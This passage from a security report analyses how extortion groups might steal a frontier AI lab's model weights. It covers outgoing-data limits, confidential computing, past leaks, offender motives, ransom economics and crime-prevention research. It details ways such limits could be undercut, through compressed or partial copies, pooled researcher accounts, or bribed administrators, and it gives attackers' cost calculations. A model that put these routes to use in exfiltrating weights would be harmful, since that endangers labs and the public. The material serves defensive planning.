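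These groups claim to have moved similar amounts of data before. Lapsus$ said it took about 1 terabyte from Nvidia in 2022, half the size of this model, and the hackers in the Mercor case claimed 4 terabytes, twice its size. Neither figure is confirmed, but even the larger one is plausible, since 4 terabytes would take only about nine hours to transfer at 1 gigabit a second. A company that allows fast outgoing transfers can't rely on the size of its weights to protect them.

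Copying time matters because companies often take days to notice an intruder. Marks & Spencer took two days, and Cloudflare took eight after someone entered its wiki in November 2023. At 1 gigabit a second, a thief could have copied the whole model long before either company reacted. At 1 megabyte a second, they would have had less than a tenth of it after two days and about a third after eight.

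### Limits on outgoing data

A lab can make weights harder to steal by limiting how fast data leaves the machines that hold them. Users mostly need text from a model, and text is tiny compared with the weights, so the limit can be generous for ordinary work and still make a full copy very slow.

In 2025 Anthropic introduced what it called preliminary controls of this kind, which limit how fast data can leave the secure systems where it keeps its weights. The controls take advantage of the weights' size, since a thief has to move far more data than a normal user. They were among the measures Anthropic aimed at non-state attackers, a category that includes the groups discussed here.

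RAND proposes much stricter limits for servers where researchers can run any code. The data leaving such a server in a year should total less than 1% of the size of the weights, and one of RAND's examples allows 400 kilobytes an hour. The table below shows how long a thief would need to steal the full 2 terabytes, or a smaller copy of 250 gigabytes, at three speeds.

| Speed | Full copy (2 TB) | Smaller copy (250 GB) |
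|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 4.4 hours | 33 minutes |
| 1 megabyte a second | 23 days | 2.9 days |
| 400 kilobytes an hour | 570 years | 71 years |

The smaller copy is there because a thief may not need the whole file. Models often still work well with each weight rounded to 4 bits (half a byte), which would shrink the example to 1 terabyte. Some models also consist of many specialised parts, only a few of which work on any given word. RAND warns that a quarter of such a model might be enough to give a thief dangerous capabilities. In the example, that would be 250 gigabytes, which would take three days to copy at 1 megabyte a second, much less time than Cloudflare took to notice its intruder. RAND advises labs to set their limits as if the weights were at least ten times smaller than they are.

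Exceptions for researchers can undo a limit on output. RAND suggests allowing each approved researcher 1 gigabyte of output a month, with perhaps 50 such accounts, which would total 600 gigabytes a year. For the model in the example, a 1% limit would be 20 gigabytes a year, so the researchers' combined allowance would be 30 times the overall limit. An intruder with one account would need about 21 years to take the smaller copy, but one who controlled all 50 would need only five months. The lab therefore needs an overall limit as well as one for each person.

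The public service is harder to limit. If a lab sends a billion answers a day and each is 2 kilobytes, it sends out 2 terabytes a day, as much as the whole model, so a limit on the company's total traffic would be useless. The lab has to limit each machine and each connection, and check that what leaves looks like answers. RAND recommends automatic alerts for sudden increases in traffic and for large amounts of output that no person could read.

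The lab also has to move full copies itself, for example when it opens a new data centre. The limit doesn't slow a thief who can use that channel, so RAND wants several people to approve each copy. A thief could also bribe or impersonate an administrator who can raise the limit. At SL4, RAND recommends enforcing the limit in hardware, so nobody can change it from a keyboard. Network limits can't stop someone from carrying a drive out of the building, or protect a forgotten copy on a server that has no limit.

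RAND's experts disagreed about this measure more than about most others. Some considered it extremely useful and thought it would barely affect legitimate work, while others thought it was ineffective and would severely harm that work. Both may be right about different parts of a lab. A server that returns only text can work under a tight limit with little disruption, but a researcher studying a model's internal calculations may produce gigabytes of data in a day. The measure would also lose much of its value if small models became dangerous, because a 4-gigabyte file takes only about an hour to copy at 1 megabyte a second.

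A limit on outgoing data works best with good detection. A limit of 1 megabyte a second gives the lab a few days to find the intruder, which helps only if somebody is looking. Lowering it to 400 kilobytes an hour comes close to preventing theft over the network.

### Encryption during use

Ordinary encryption stops protecting the weights once a server decrypts them to run the model. Confidential computing is meant to protect them while they are in use. The processor sets aside an area of memory that other programs cannot read, including the operating system and the administrator's tools. Before the machine receives the decryption key, it must send a report, signed by the chip, showing that it is running exactly the software the lab approved. If an intruder has changed that software, the report doesn't match and the key system does not release the key.

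Confidential computing would be particularly useful against groups that steal administrators' logins, because an administrator could restart or repair a server without being able to read the weights on it. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was an important next step, and RAND included it in SL4, but judged in mid-2024 that it was not ready for everyday use with leading models. It has since become easier to obtain, because cloud companies now rent out AI chips that support it. Protecting a very large model is still harder than protecting one chip, because the model is spread over many chips and the data must stay protected as it moves between them.

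The protection also depends on the chips and their software having no serious flaws. In January 2024, researchers disclosed a flaw in graphics chips that let one program read data another had left in the chip's memory, which could include weights. RAND warns that AI chips are relatively new and may also leak information through their power use, temperature or sound. Exploiting such leaks takes skills and physical access that the groups in this report have rarely shown, so the leaks are a greater concern with state attackers.

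Confidential computing also doesn't verify that the approved software is safe. If that software has a function that returns weights, the chip will run it. An insider who can approve new software can approve a version that copies the model. The lab still has to control what the software can release and who can change it.

### Weights that have already leaked

At least three companies have lost control of a model's weights. Only one of these leaks began with a break-in, and the models were much smaller than today's leading ones.

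In October 2022, intruders broke into the code repositories of NovelAI, a company that sells AI tools for writing stories and making pictures. Its source code and the weights of its image model soon spread through file-sharing networks. This is the closest case to the threat discussed here, because extortion groups regularly break into code repositories. But the model's files were only a few gigabytes each, small enough to copy in an hour or two even at 1 megabyte a second. A frontier lab can avoid this mistake by keeping its weights out of its code repository, as OpenAI says it does.

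In February 2023, Meta began offering the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, somebody posted a link on the forum 4chan that let anyone download them. The largest version had 65 billion weights, which at two bytes each is 130 gigabytes. Nobody had to break into Meta, because it had already sent copies to people outside the company and could not control what they did with them.

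In January 2024, an unknown user posted a model called "miqu" on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Arthur Mensch, the head of the French company Mistral, confirmed that it was a version of one of the company's older models and said an employee of an early customer had leaked it. The leaked copy was compressed, with its weights rounded to fewer bits, but people still found it impressive. This supports RAND's advice not to base a limit on the full size of the weights.

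RAND counts the Meta and Mistral leaks as one certain and one arguable case of the public permanently gaining one of the most capable models of its time. Both leaks came from people who had received the weights legitimately. A lab can avoid this kind of leak by never giving its weights to outsiders, but if it installs its model on customers' machines, it has to trust their staff as well as its own.

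### The public record on weight theft

The International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence by international experts, stated that no theft of model weights had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025. That presumably refers to leading general-purpose models, since intruders did take NovelAI's weights. None of the 2026 incidents at AI labs and their suppliers described so far is known to have involved weight theft.

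The most serious public accusation of copying in 2026 involved distillation, in which a company sends a model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. In September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of using distillation on a huge scale to extract capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Distillation produces an imitation, which may be very good, but never the original weights. Limits on outgoing data would do little to stop it, because the answers look like ordinary use. It also suits extortion groups poorly, since it needs expensive training and produces no stolen file with which to threaten the victim.

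The lack of confirmed thefts is weaker evidence about states than about extortion groups. A spy who copied a model would try to keep the theft secret, and several national security experts told RAND that most of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public. An extortion group usually wants its victim to know about the theft, and often wants the public to know too. If Lapsus$ or ShinyHunters had stolen a leading model, they would probably have boasted about it, unless the lab had quickly paid them to stay silent.

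## What motivates them, and would they want weights?

Most thieves would have to spend months on a well-defended lab to get past its barriers. Whether an extortion group would bother depends on what its members want and what they could gain from a stolen model. There is fairly good evidence on why young people commit minor computer crimes, but much less on why some go on to extort large companies. A market for stolen weights is even harder to judge, because nobody has publicly confirmed a sale.

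### Money, reputation and amusement

Many of the researchers whose views the Cyber Safety Review Board collected thought the groups it studied mainly wanted money. The groups sold stolen data, extorted companies, stole cryptocurrency and in a few cases mined it.

Lapsus$'s motives were harder to explain. The group said publicly that it cared only about profit, but it often demanded payment, failed to follow up and moved on to the next victim. The Board thought notoriety, amusement and ideology were also plausible motives. Humiliating famous companies improved the group's standing among other criminals. In its public chats, the group also expressed radical opposition to Brazil's health policies during the COVID-19 pandemic, which may be why it attacked the Ministry of Health. The Board could not tell whether members had different motives or whether some ran their own campaigns under the group's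 name.

According to Lenta.ru's *Группировка Lapsus$* (2026), a Russian news article, the group first asked the chipmaker Nvidia for money, then told it to remove the limits on cryptocurrency mining built into its graphics cards. Many owners of the cards would have welcomed that, but it would have been an odd demand from a group that only wanted money. Hackers with a copy of a lab's weights could similarly demand that the lab publish an older model or drop a restriction their followers dislike.

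Later groups seem to have been better at collecting money. One ShinyHunters suspect and his associates allegedly received an average of about $500,000 per organisation they hit. But money doesn't seem to be their only aim either. The security researcher Nandakishore Harikumar, quoted by eSecurity Planet, said of the combined group's Telegram channel in 2025 that "clout and chaos are as much the objectives as money". ShinyHunters also stole data on thousands of FBI agents, a theft likely to attract intense police attention.

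Fame and money are hard to tell apart as motives from what these groups do, because a frightening reputation helps persuade victims to pay. A boast on Telegram may be an advertisement, a joke or both.

### What studies of young offenders found

Britain's National Crime Agency, which investigates serious and organised crime, has asked young hackers about their motives. Its 2017 report drew on interviews with people police had arrested or cautioned, visits to others at the edge of malicious hacking, and academic studies. According to Professional Security, the average age of suspects and people arrested in the agency's cybercrime investigations in 2015 was 17, compared with 37 in its drugs cases and 39 in its economic crime cases.

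BBC News' *Free hacking tools 'help young into cyber-crime'* reported that few of these young people set out to make money. Many enjoyed solving technical problems or wanted to prove themselves to their peers. One offender, jailed for computer misuse and fraud, told officers that "it made me popular", according to Help Net Security's *What motivates youngsters to get into cybercrime?*. Another, who had broken into a US government website, said, "I did it to impress the people in the hacking community", Fox News reported.

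The National Crime Agency's *Pathways Into Cyber Crime* (2017) draws on a relatively small number of interviews, as its summary acknowledges. Everyone interviewed had also come to the attention of the police, and people talking to an officer have good reason to emphasize curiosity over greed.

The National Crime Agency's *Youth Pathways into Cyber Crime in the UK* (2022) found broadly the same motives five years later. It described a common pathway in which someone knocks a young gamer offline with a denial-of-service attack, a flood of internet traffic. The gamer works out how it happened, finds a website that sells such attacks and uses it for revenge. The agency judged, with only moderate confidence, that a sense of belonging and "kudos" in online networks was probably a key reason why some continue.

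Most of these young people stopped after contact with the police or after leaving the friends who had encouraged them. Eight (12%) of the 67 whose denial-of-service cases the National Crime Agency examined went on to more serious computer crimes. The sample is small, so the true rate among similar cases could easily be between 6% and 22%.

*Cyber Offending Among Young People*, a survey of 725 students on IT courses, supports the social explanation. Having friends who offend and having been a victim were both linked to all three types of technical offence the survey covered. This fits the story of the gamer who wants revenge, but the survey can't show which came first, and young hackers may make friends with other hackers after they start offending.

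For *Cybercrime is (often) boring*, Collier, Clayton and colleagues at the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre held eleven interview sessions with people who ran "booter" services, which sell denial-of-service attacks, and searched an archive of more than 70 million posts from underground forums. Hackers earned respect for technical skill and creativity, but running a booter mostly meant fixing servers, answering complaints and replacing blocked payment accounts. One former operator called it a place "where you learn nothing new". Collier and colleagues thought the work's low status was a key cause of burnout.

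Larger surveys show how common minor offending is. Davidson, Aiken and Phillips surveyed 8,000 people aged 16 to 19 in nine European countries (University of East London, 2022). Of these, 48% reported criminal behaviour online within a year, according to the abstract of *European Youth Cybercrime, Online Harm and Online Risk Taking*. The offences included hacking, but also hate speech, fraud and moving money for criminals.

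Estimates of how common hacking is vary widely. In *Assessing the Factors Associated With the Detection of Juvenile Hacking Behaviors*, 7.3% of 51,059 young people said they had hacked at least once, while *Distinct group, distinct traits?* put technical hacking at 1.3% of 1,223 respondents. Much of the difference probably comes from whom the researchers surveyed and what they asked. In the larger sample, only about a quarter of the hackers said anyone had found out about their most recent hack, so interviews with people the police have caught may miss most hackers.

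Researchers also cannot predict very well who will offend. *Intention to hack?* used answers from 3,985 people aged 16 to 19 to test a standard psychological model of how intentions lead to behaviour. The model accounted for only about a third of the variation in criminal hacking, though that is respectable for a survey.

These findings apply only partly to major extortion. Someone who gets round a school's internet filter lives very differently from someone negotiating a ransom of several million dollars. But the findings about friends and reputation probably help explain how members of these groups got started, since the Com is a social network and Lapsus$ performed for an audience of thousands.

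The finding that few young hackers want money is less likely to hold. The Cyber Safety Review Board's chair and deputy chair wrote in their introduction to its review of Lapsus$ that curious young people now encounter a "vast global for-profit online criminal landscape" that did not exist in the 1980s. Someone who starts hacking for praise at 15 may still be doing it at 20 for the income. Researchers seem to have published little based on interviews with members of large extortion groups, so nobody knows how often this happens.

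### What makes something worth stealing

Criminology also has theories that focus little on motives. In 1979 the American sociologists Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson proposed the routine activity approach. They argued that a direct theft or assault requires a motivated offender, a suitable target and the absence of a capable guardian, meaning anyone whose presence would discourage the crime, in the same place at the same time. Crime can therefore rise even if the number of people willing to commit it stays the same. Cohen and Felson used this to explain why burglary and theft rose in the United States after the Second World War, even though many people were getting richer. More homes stood empty during the day, and they contained more goods that were valuable and easy to carry.

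Cohen and Felson judged a target's suitability by four factors. Value is how much the offender wants the target, which may differ from its price. Inertia is anything that makes the target hard to move, such as weight or a lock. Visibility is whether offenders know about it, and access is how easily they can reach it.

The theory needs some adjustment for computer crime, because a hacker can be on another continent and attack while everyone at the company is asleep. A network connection replaces the shared place, and the guardian may be a monitoring program or a help-desk worker who asks an extra question. Cohen and Felson were writing about burglars, so the ratings in the table below only illustrate how their tests might apply to four things hackers steal.

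| Target | Value to an extortion group | Inertia | Visibility | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptocurrency | High, and they can spend it | Almost none | High, since many balances are public | Needs the owner's keys or a deceived owner |
| Customer records | Moderate, through ransom or fraud | Usually low | High, since most companies hold them | Open to many staff and suppliers |
| Source code | Uncertain, mostly ransom and fame | Usually low | High at any software company | Open to many engineers |
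| Model weights | Possibly very high, but hard to turn into cash | High if the lab limits outgoing data, otherwise low | Everyone knows they exist, but few know where the files are | Open to few people at a well-defended lab |

Cryptocurrency does best on these tests, and customer records are the easiest to find and reach. Weights are a poor target at a lab that limits both access and copying speed. At a careless lab, they are like source code, which these groups have stolen many times, but could bring a much higher ransom. A lab has the most control over inertia and access, since it cannot make its leading model less valuable or keep the model's existence secret for long.

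The tests leave out how a thief would benefit from what they steal. A thief with stolen weights could mainly demand a ransom, use the model, sell it or publish it.

### Demanding a ransom

Ransom is the method these groups know best. Ransoming a model would not require AI chips, and they could prove they had it by sending the lab a small part of the file to compare with its own copy.

How much a lab should be willing to pay depends on how far payment reduces the chance of publication. Suppose that publication would cost the lab an amount *L*, and that the thieves would publish with probability *p* if it refused and *q* if it paid. A lab that cared only about money would pay at most

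(*p* − *q*) × *L*

Suppose a lab would lose $500 million if the thieves published or sold its weights, and it thinks paying would cut the chance of that from 80% to 30%. The most it would pay is $250 million. If it expects the thieves to publish or sell the weights whatever it does, a payment is worth nothing to it.

A group that wants large ransoms therefore needs a reputation for keeping its promises. That is hard to build when members come and go and the group's name is in dispute. In autumn 2026, a victim of ShinyHunters could hardly have been sure which of several claimants to the name it was paying.

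Delay also weakens the thieves' position. If free models would catch up with the stolen one in six months, and each month of the lab's lead is worth $50 million, publication would cost the lab $300 million on the first day but only $200 million after two months of talks. A lab that fears what criminals would do with the model might put the loss much higher. A lab might also refuse to pay, as Coinbase did, because paying would encourage the next thief.

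### Running the model

The group could keep the weights and use the model. The 2-terabyte model in the earlier example needs at least that much memory on AI chips. If each chip has 192 gigabytes, the weights alone would take up 11 chips. At a rental price of, say, $3 an hour per chip, those would cost about $24,000 a month.

Few teenagers could pay that, but a group that has collected millions could. Training a model costs far more than running one for a small group. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's study of weight security, said in *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that training GPT-4 had cost an estimated $78 million and Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. At the time, answers from a large model usually cost less than half a cent per 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). These prices are old, but the difference is still vast. Nevo added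 that a thief would need some machine-learning skill and might have to work out details of the model's design, but he considered these minor obstacles.

Renting chips also leaves payment records, and the cloud company may notice an unusual customer. Criminals can use stolen cloud accounts instead, as the attacker behind LiteLLM's October release seemed to be preparing to do, but the account's owner will probably notice 11 expensive chips.

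Most people who just want to use a powerful model have easier options than stealing its weights, such as downloading a free model or misusing someone else's login. The forum members who used Claude Mythos Preview said they were curious, and they satisfied that curiosity without the weights. A stolen copy offers more only to someone who needs lasting use without logs or refusals and can't get what they need from a free model retrained not to refuse.

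The gap between free and stolen models may matter for longer in serious misuse than in business. When Rodriguez and Harris asked Nevo whether weights lose their value once a better generation appears, he replied that it depends on the purpose. A model that can help somebody do something terrible can still do so after its developer has released a better one.

### Selling a copy

Dave Banerjee, who writes about the security of AI models, doubts that stolen weights would bring in much money. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a blog post he describes as hastily written, he suggests that some countries might pay more than $100 million, but gives several reasons why they might not.

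A buyer could not easily make money by offering the model to the public. Even a state such as Russia, in his example, lacks the chips and the scale to match OpenAI's prices. If the lab had not yet released the stolen model, it could respond by releasing its best model and selling access more cheaply.

A buyer would also learn little from the weights about how to build the next model. Banerjee says they reveal the model's architecture (how its parts fit together) but not much else. He makes an exception for a model trained on the lab's internal documents, because a buyer could try to extract the lab's secrets by questioning it. And if free models are only a couple of months behind the leading ones, the buyer is paying for a lead of only a couple of months.

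These are good arguments against a large market for a model that the public can already use. But Banerjee himself thinks an unreleased model could be worth much more, particularly if it speeds up AI research. For example, a lagging country could catch up much more easily if it stole a model that made its researchers five times as productive. The best customers would then be a few states and large companies with the chips to use such a model.

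Those customers are difficult for a young extortionist to deal with. A state that badly wants the weights may prefer to steal them itself, since its own spies won't sell a second copy to its rivals. A buyer can't check that the seller has deleted the file, and the seller risks dealing with an undercover police officer. A company that bought the model would also have to hide it. Banerjee suggests that a lab could train its model to give a particular response to a secret phrase, then try the phrase on any suspicious model that appeared online.

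Companies also have legal or at least safer ways to get a similar model without trusting a blackmailer. They can download a free one or imitate a leading one through distillation, as US agencies accuse six Chinese companies of doing.

### The claimed sale of Mercor's data

In July 2026, a website in the name of Lapsus$ announced that the group was retiring. According to Lenta.ru, the notice boasted of many seven-figure ransoms, said that the group had fully achieved its financial goals and mocked the investigators who had pursued it. The notice also claimed that Chinese companies had bought all the data that Lapsus$ took from Mercor. The group planned to sell the data once more, to a single buyer, for $150,000.

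Nobody has confirmed any of this. Even the notice's authorship is doubtful. The security firm AhnLab's *July 2026 Dark Web Issue Trend Report* (2026) attributed it only to "a website claiming to be LAPSUS$". An automated tracker, SOCRadar's *Ransomware Intelligence* (2026), had already listed Mercor's data as published on the group's leak site. Such trackers are weak evidence, but if this one was right, the buyers paid for data that was already available for free.

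The price is also low, at a small fraction of the ransoms in the same notice. Earlier sales may have used up most of the data's value, or there may never have been many buyers. The notice emphasized recordings of faces and voices and other personal details, which are useful for fraud but reveal little about how labs train their models. Even if the whole notice were true, it would show a market for personal data, not for weights.

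Chinese companies seem to want the kind of data that Mercor produces. According to *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*, a Russian business news article by Куликова, the founders of two other AI data companies, Micro1 and Scale AI, criticised Mercor for selling training data to Chinese clients. Mercor's chief executive rejected accusations that this helped anyone copy OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The dispute doesn't concern the stolen files, but companies that can order such data from Mercor have little need to buy it from thieves.

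The retirement deserves little weight, because there had been one before. On 11 September 2025, Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters also said it was closing because it had met its objectives, and denied that police pressure was the reason, according to ZeroFox's *Prominent Threat Collective Announces Disbandment*. But eSecurity Planet reported that the farewell mentioned eight people police had raided or arrested since April 2024. heise online's *Cyber gang "Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters" announces farewell* noted that the group was still boasting on social media about attacks. Two months later, the group was posting pictures of CrowdStrike's internal screens.

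### Publishing for fame

The thieves could avoid most of these difficulties by publishing the weights, since they wouldn't need chips, a buyer or the victim's trust. Other people would cover the cost of running the model, and their use of it would be proof of what the thieves had done.

Fame is a plausible motive for such a theft. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that less capable attackers usually want money or act "for the lols", which he called a surprisingly common reason. Young hackers told the National Crime Agency much the same. A leading lab's weights would be the most impressive thing anyone in these circles had stolen. Publishing them would also suit people who find routine work dull. It is a single spectacular act, whereas a group that sold access would soon be fixing servers and answering complaints, like the booter operators in the Cambridge study.

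Some thieves might publish weights on principle. Banerjee's list of people who might steal weights includes activists who believe that AI models should be free for everyone. His doubts about profit don't apply to these activists or to anyone who wants fame. The doubts apply only weakly to a group that wants a ransom, because the ransom depends on how much publication would harm the lab, not on what the thieves could earn by running the model.

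A wish for fame also makes a thief's threat to publish more believable. Once the victim has refused to pay, a purely commercial thief gains nothing by publishing except a reputation that might help next time, while a thief who wants fame would enjoy publishing anyway. That also gives the lab less reason to expect that paying will prevent publication.

Banerjee thinks it very unlikely that less capable attackers will steal a leading model, unless AI gives attackers a large advantage over defenders. Even then he would not worry much about them, because states would be "worse and scarier". He is probably right about skill and resources, but he overlooks what each thief would do with the weights. A state has good reasons to keep the theft secret, and Banerjee notes that releasing a stolen American model would hurt the state diplomatically, so one more government would then have the model. If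 a teenager published the weights, every government and criminal group with enough chips would have them.

The obvious risk of publishing stolen weights is police attention. A theft of this kind would bring in intelligence agencies as well as ordinary investigators, and boasting would give them more leads. It is uncertain how much the prospect of punishment deters these hackers, but a group that was willing to steal from the FBI does not seem especially cautious.

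### Whether it would be worth the time

A group that cares mostly about money also has to consider what it could earn from other work. The ShinyHunters suspect and his associates allegedly received $70 million over roughly 20 months, or about $3.5 million a month. If they had stopped all other work for six months to attack one AI lab, they would have given up about $21 million. With a 5% chance of success, they would need to expect a payment of more than $420 million to make up for that. With a 20% chance, they would need $105 million, close to the price that Banerjee thinks a state might pay.

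The calculation relies on an allegation and invented chances of success, but the general point is fairly safe. Ordinary companies pay well enough, and are easy enough to steal from, that a planned campaign against a well-defended lab looks like a poor investment. This may partly explain why nobody has publicly confirmed that an extortion group has tried to steal a leading model's weights.

The calculation changes if the group gets into a lab by chance, for example with a password from a batch it bought or through a supplier it was robbing anyway. These groups often find victims this way. Spending two weeks looking for the weights would then cost about $1.75 million in lost income. At a 5% chance of success, a payment of $35 million would justify the search, and members who would enjoy the fame would accept less.

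## Does blocking opportunities or punishing offenders reduce such attacks?

If extortionists compare a search for weights with easier work, a lab can protect itself by making the search longer and less likely to succeed. Governments can also try to deter hackers by catching and punishing them. Criminologists have studied both approaches for decades, mostly with burglars and car thieves, and one type of online crime also provides good evidence.

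### Making the crime harder

The British criminologist Ronald Clarke developed situational crime prevention while working for the Home Office in the 1970s and early 1980s. He argued that changing the situation in which a crime happens is often easier than changing the people who commit it. Clarke and his colleague Derek Cornish later grouped 25 techniques under five aims: to increase the effort a crime takes, increase its risks, reduce its rewards, reduce provocations and remove excuses.

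Many ordinary security measures fit these aims. Security keys and limits on outgoing data increase the effort an attack takes, and alerts on large downloads increase the risk of getting caught. Credentials that expire within an hour reduce the reward for stealing them. A clear rule against sharing logins removes an employee's excuse for doing it.

One of Clarke's best-known examples is the steering lock. West Germany required the locks on all cars in the early 1960s, and car theft fell. Britain required them only on new cars, from 1971. Thieves stole fewer new cars but turned to older ones.

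### Do blocked offenders go elsewhere?

What happened to older British cars is an example of displacement, in which crime shifts to another target, place or method after somebody blocks the first. Displacement is the most common objection to situational crime prevention, because if thieves always found another victim, locks would protect their owners without reducing crime.

In 2009 the criminologists Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of situational measures that had looked for displacement or made it possible to do so. Across 574 observations, they found displacement in 26% and the opposite effect, diffusion of benefits, in 27%. Diffusion means that crime also falls among unprotected targets, perhaps because offenders don't know where the protection stops. When crime did move, the increase elsewhere was on average smaller than the original reduction.

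According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, two reviewers independently checked each observation for evidence "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, and the results are only a general guide. The 26% figure is a share of observations, not the share of blocked crimes that moved. But a later review, *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, covered 43 studies of measures across larger areas and also found that displacement was not common.

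These findings may apply only weakly to a hacker who wants to breach one particular company. A burglar who finds a street well protected has to travel elsewhere, learn a new area and risk arrest at the scene, so he may give up. A hacker can call the same help desk again an hour later under another name, from another country, and loses little if the call fails.

A hacker with a fixed target is more likely to change methods than victims. If the possible routes into a company cost *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on, a sensible hacker pays

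min(*c*₁, *c*₂, …, *c*ₙ)

Suppose an attacker could get into a company by building a fake login page for $3,000, deceiving the help desk for $4,000 or bribing a contractor for $15,000. If the company gives everyone security keys, which defeat the fake page, the cheapest way in costs only $1,000 more. If it also fixes its help desk, the cheapest way in costs $15,000. A company may therefore see little benefit from each improvement until it has closed all the cheap routes.

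The main risk to attackers of trying again is that each failed attempt gives the company a chance to notice them. The company can increase that risk by treating a failed call to the help desk as a warning that another may follow, and by telling every support worker about it.

Most of these groups have not been so attached to one victim. In June 2025, the FBI warned that Scattered Spider had recently shifted to retailers and airlines (Krebs, 2025, *UK Arrests Four in 'Scattered Spider' Ransom Group*). A group that mainly wants money can extort thousands of other companies. But only a handful of companies have a frontier model, so a group that wants the fame of stealing one has few other targets and more reason to persist.

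### Who benefits when thieves move on

A retailer that drives hackers away has solved its problem, even if they attack another company the next day. Society benefits only if the next attack does less harm or never happens.

Suppose that better security at retailers blocks 100 attacks, each of which would have done £10 million of damage. The retailers save £1 billion. If 25 of the attacks move to similar companies, society still saves £750 million. But if one of those 25 instead steals a model from an AI lab with weaker protection, society ends up worse off if the theft does more than £760 million of harm, about two and a half times the profit that Marks & Spencer expected to lose from a single attack.

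These numbers are invented, and they don't justify leaving retailers exposed. But they show why AI labs need to improve at least as fast as the companies around them. If banks and retailers fix their help desks first, a lab that does nothing becomes a relatively easier target.

A lab with better security than its competitors may escape an attack, but if thieves publish a competitor's model, criminals can use it against everyone, including the more secure lab. Society's safety therefore depends on the security of the least protected lab with a dangerous model, and each lab has a selfish reason to want its competitors to be secure.

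Measures that protect many companies at once leave hackers fewer easy targets to switch to. If a login provider turns on stronger checks for all its customers, a trick that fails at one customer won't work at the others. West Germany took the same approach when it required steering locks on all cars.

### Certainty and severity of punishment

Deterrence means discouraging crime through the fear of punishment. In a 2013 review of the research, the criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded that the certainty of getting caught deters people much more than the severity of the sentence. He found little evidence that lengthening already long prison sentences deters many more people.

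A 2% chance of ten years in prison and a 40% chance of six months both average 2.4 months, so a purely calculating offender would care equally about them. Nagin's conclusion implies that the likelier, shorter sentence would deter more people. People tend to ignore small risks and give little weight to distant events, and teenagers probably do so more than most.

In computer crime, the risk of being caught is often small and punishment often comes late. Most of the young hackers in the large survey described earlier said nobody had found out about their latest hack. A court sentenced Scattered Spider's Tyler Buchanan more than four years after his phishing campaign. A 17-year-old may not worry much about a punishment that is four years away.

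Deterrence also depends on the risk that offenders perceive, which may differ from the real one. It won't improve if police catch more hackers but nobody in the Com hears about it, and it may improve if members wrongly believe that police have infiltrated their chat channels.

### The evidence from attacks for hire

The best evidence on policing online crime comes from the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's studies of booters, which are services that sell denial-of-service attacks. These attacks are unusually easy to count because researchers can set up machines that look like badly configured servers, wait for attackers to use them, and record the targets.

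In *Booting the Booters*, Collier, Thomas and colleagues analysed five years of these records, starting in 2014. They also collected the running totals that booters publish on their websites. They used a statistical model to predict the number of attacks each week from earlier trends and the time of year, then checked whether attacks fell below the prediction after arrests, court cases, website seizures and other events.

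*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) examines an international operation that began in December 2022, when police seized 49 web domains belonging to the 48 largest booters, about half of those operating at the time. Police seized another 13 domains in May 2023. The paper combines millions of attack records with data on who visited the seized sites.

| Event | Change in attacks |
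|---|---|
| Widely reported court cases | No consistent effect |
| Seizures of single booters | Significant but short-lived falls |
| A hacking forum bans booter adverts, October 2016 | Fewer attacks worldwide for 13 weeks |
| FBI arrests three operators and seizes 15 domains, December 2018 | Down by a third for at least 10 weeks |
| Police seize 49 domains, December 2022 | Down by 20–40%, for about six weeks at most |
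| Police seize 13 more domains, May 2023 | Little effect |

The forum ban followed a phone call between the forum's owner and an FBI agent. The ban seems to have reduced attacks for longer than any court sentence did, even though some booter users moved to a new forum, which gained almost 800 members before it closed.

After the 2022 seizures, more than half of the booters came back under new addresses, typically within a day. But the new sites received 80–90% fewer visitors, because customers had lost track of them or no longer trusted them. Some operators gave up, but Vu and colleagues concluded that the market was fairly resilient. Some of the researchers had helped the police plan the operation, which makes their modest verdict more believable.

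Warning adverts cost less than the seizures and may have worked better than most of them. From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google adverts warning people in the UK who searched for booters that the attacks were illegal. The adverts cost a few thousand pounds. Attacks on British targets stopped growing for about six months, while attacks on other countries continued to rise.

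The comparison with other countries makes a worldwide change a less likely explanation for the result, although something else in Britain could have contributed. The effect faded soon after the adverts stopped. Police elsewhere in Europe later tried similar adverts, with mixed results.

The National Crime Agency set up fake booter sites in 2022. People who registered to order attacks got a warning instead, and police visited a few of them. The aim was to make customers distrust real booter sites too.

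The same tactics would probably have less effect on an extortion group than they had on booters. Many booter customers wrongly believe that their attacks are legal, so they can learn otherwise from an advert. People who demand a ransom from a transport authority already know that it is a crime. Booters also depend on casual customers being able to find their websites, while an extortion group finds its own victims.

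Daniel Thomas, one of the researchers, said in Help Net Security's *Targeted online messaging dissuading young gamers from getting involved in cybercrime* that the low status of booters also makes their market easier to disrupt. Stealing a famous company's data carries high status in these circles.

The advantage of disrupting shared services over punishing individuals is more likely to apply to extortion groups. These groups buy stolen passwords and SIM swaps from others and meet on the same chat platforms, so closing one large market can affect many groups at once. The Cyber Safety Review Board cites an international operation against Genesis Market, a criminal marketplace, that led to the arrest of many of its users. Judging by the booter studies, police would have to repeat such operations every few months to keep attacks down.

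### What happened to the hackers

Police have caught several well-known members of Lapsus$ and Scattered Spider, and courts have given some of them long sentences.

| Person | Main offences | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Arion Kurtaj | Attacks by Lapsus$, including one on Rockstar Games | Indefinite hospital order, December 2023 |
| Noah Urban | Fraud and cryptocurrency theft with Scattered Spider | Ten years in prison, August 2025 |
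| Thalha Jubair | Attack on Transport for London | Five and a half years, July 2026 |
| Owen Flowers | Attack on Transport for London; conspiracy to hack two US healthcare companies | Five and a half years, July 2026 |
| Tyler Buchanan | Phishing companies and stealing cryptocurrency | Six years in prison, November 2026 |

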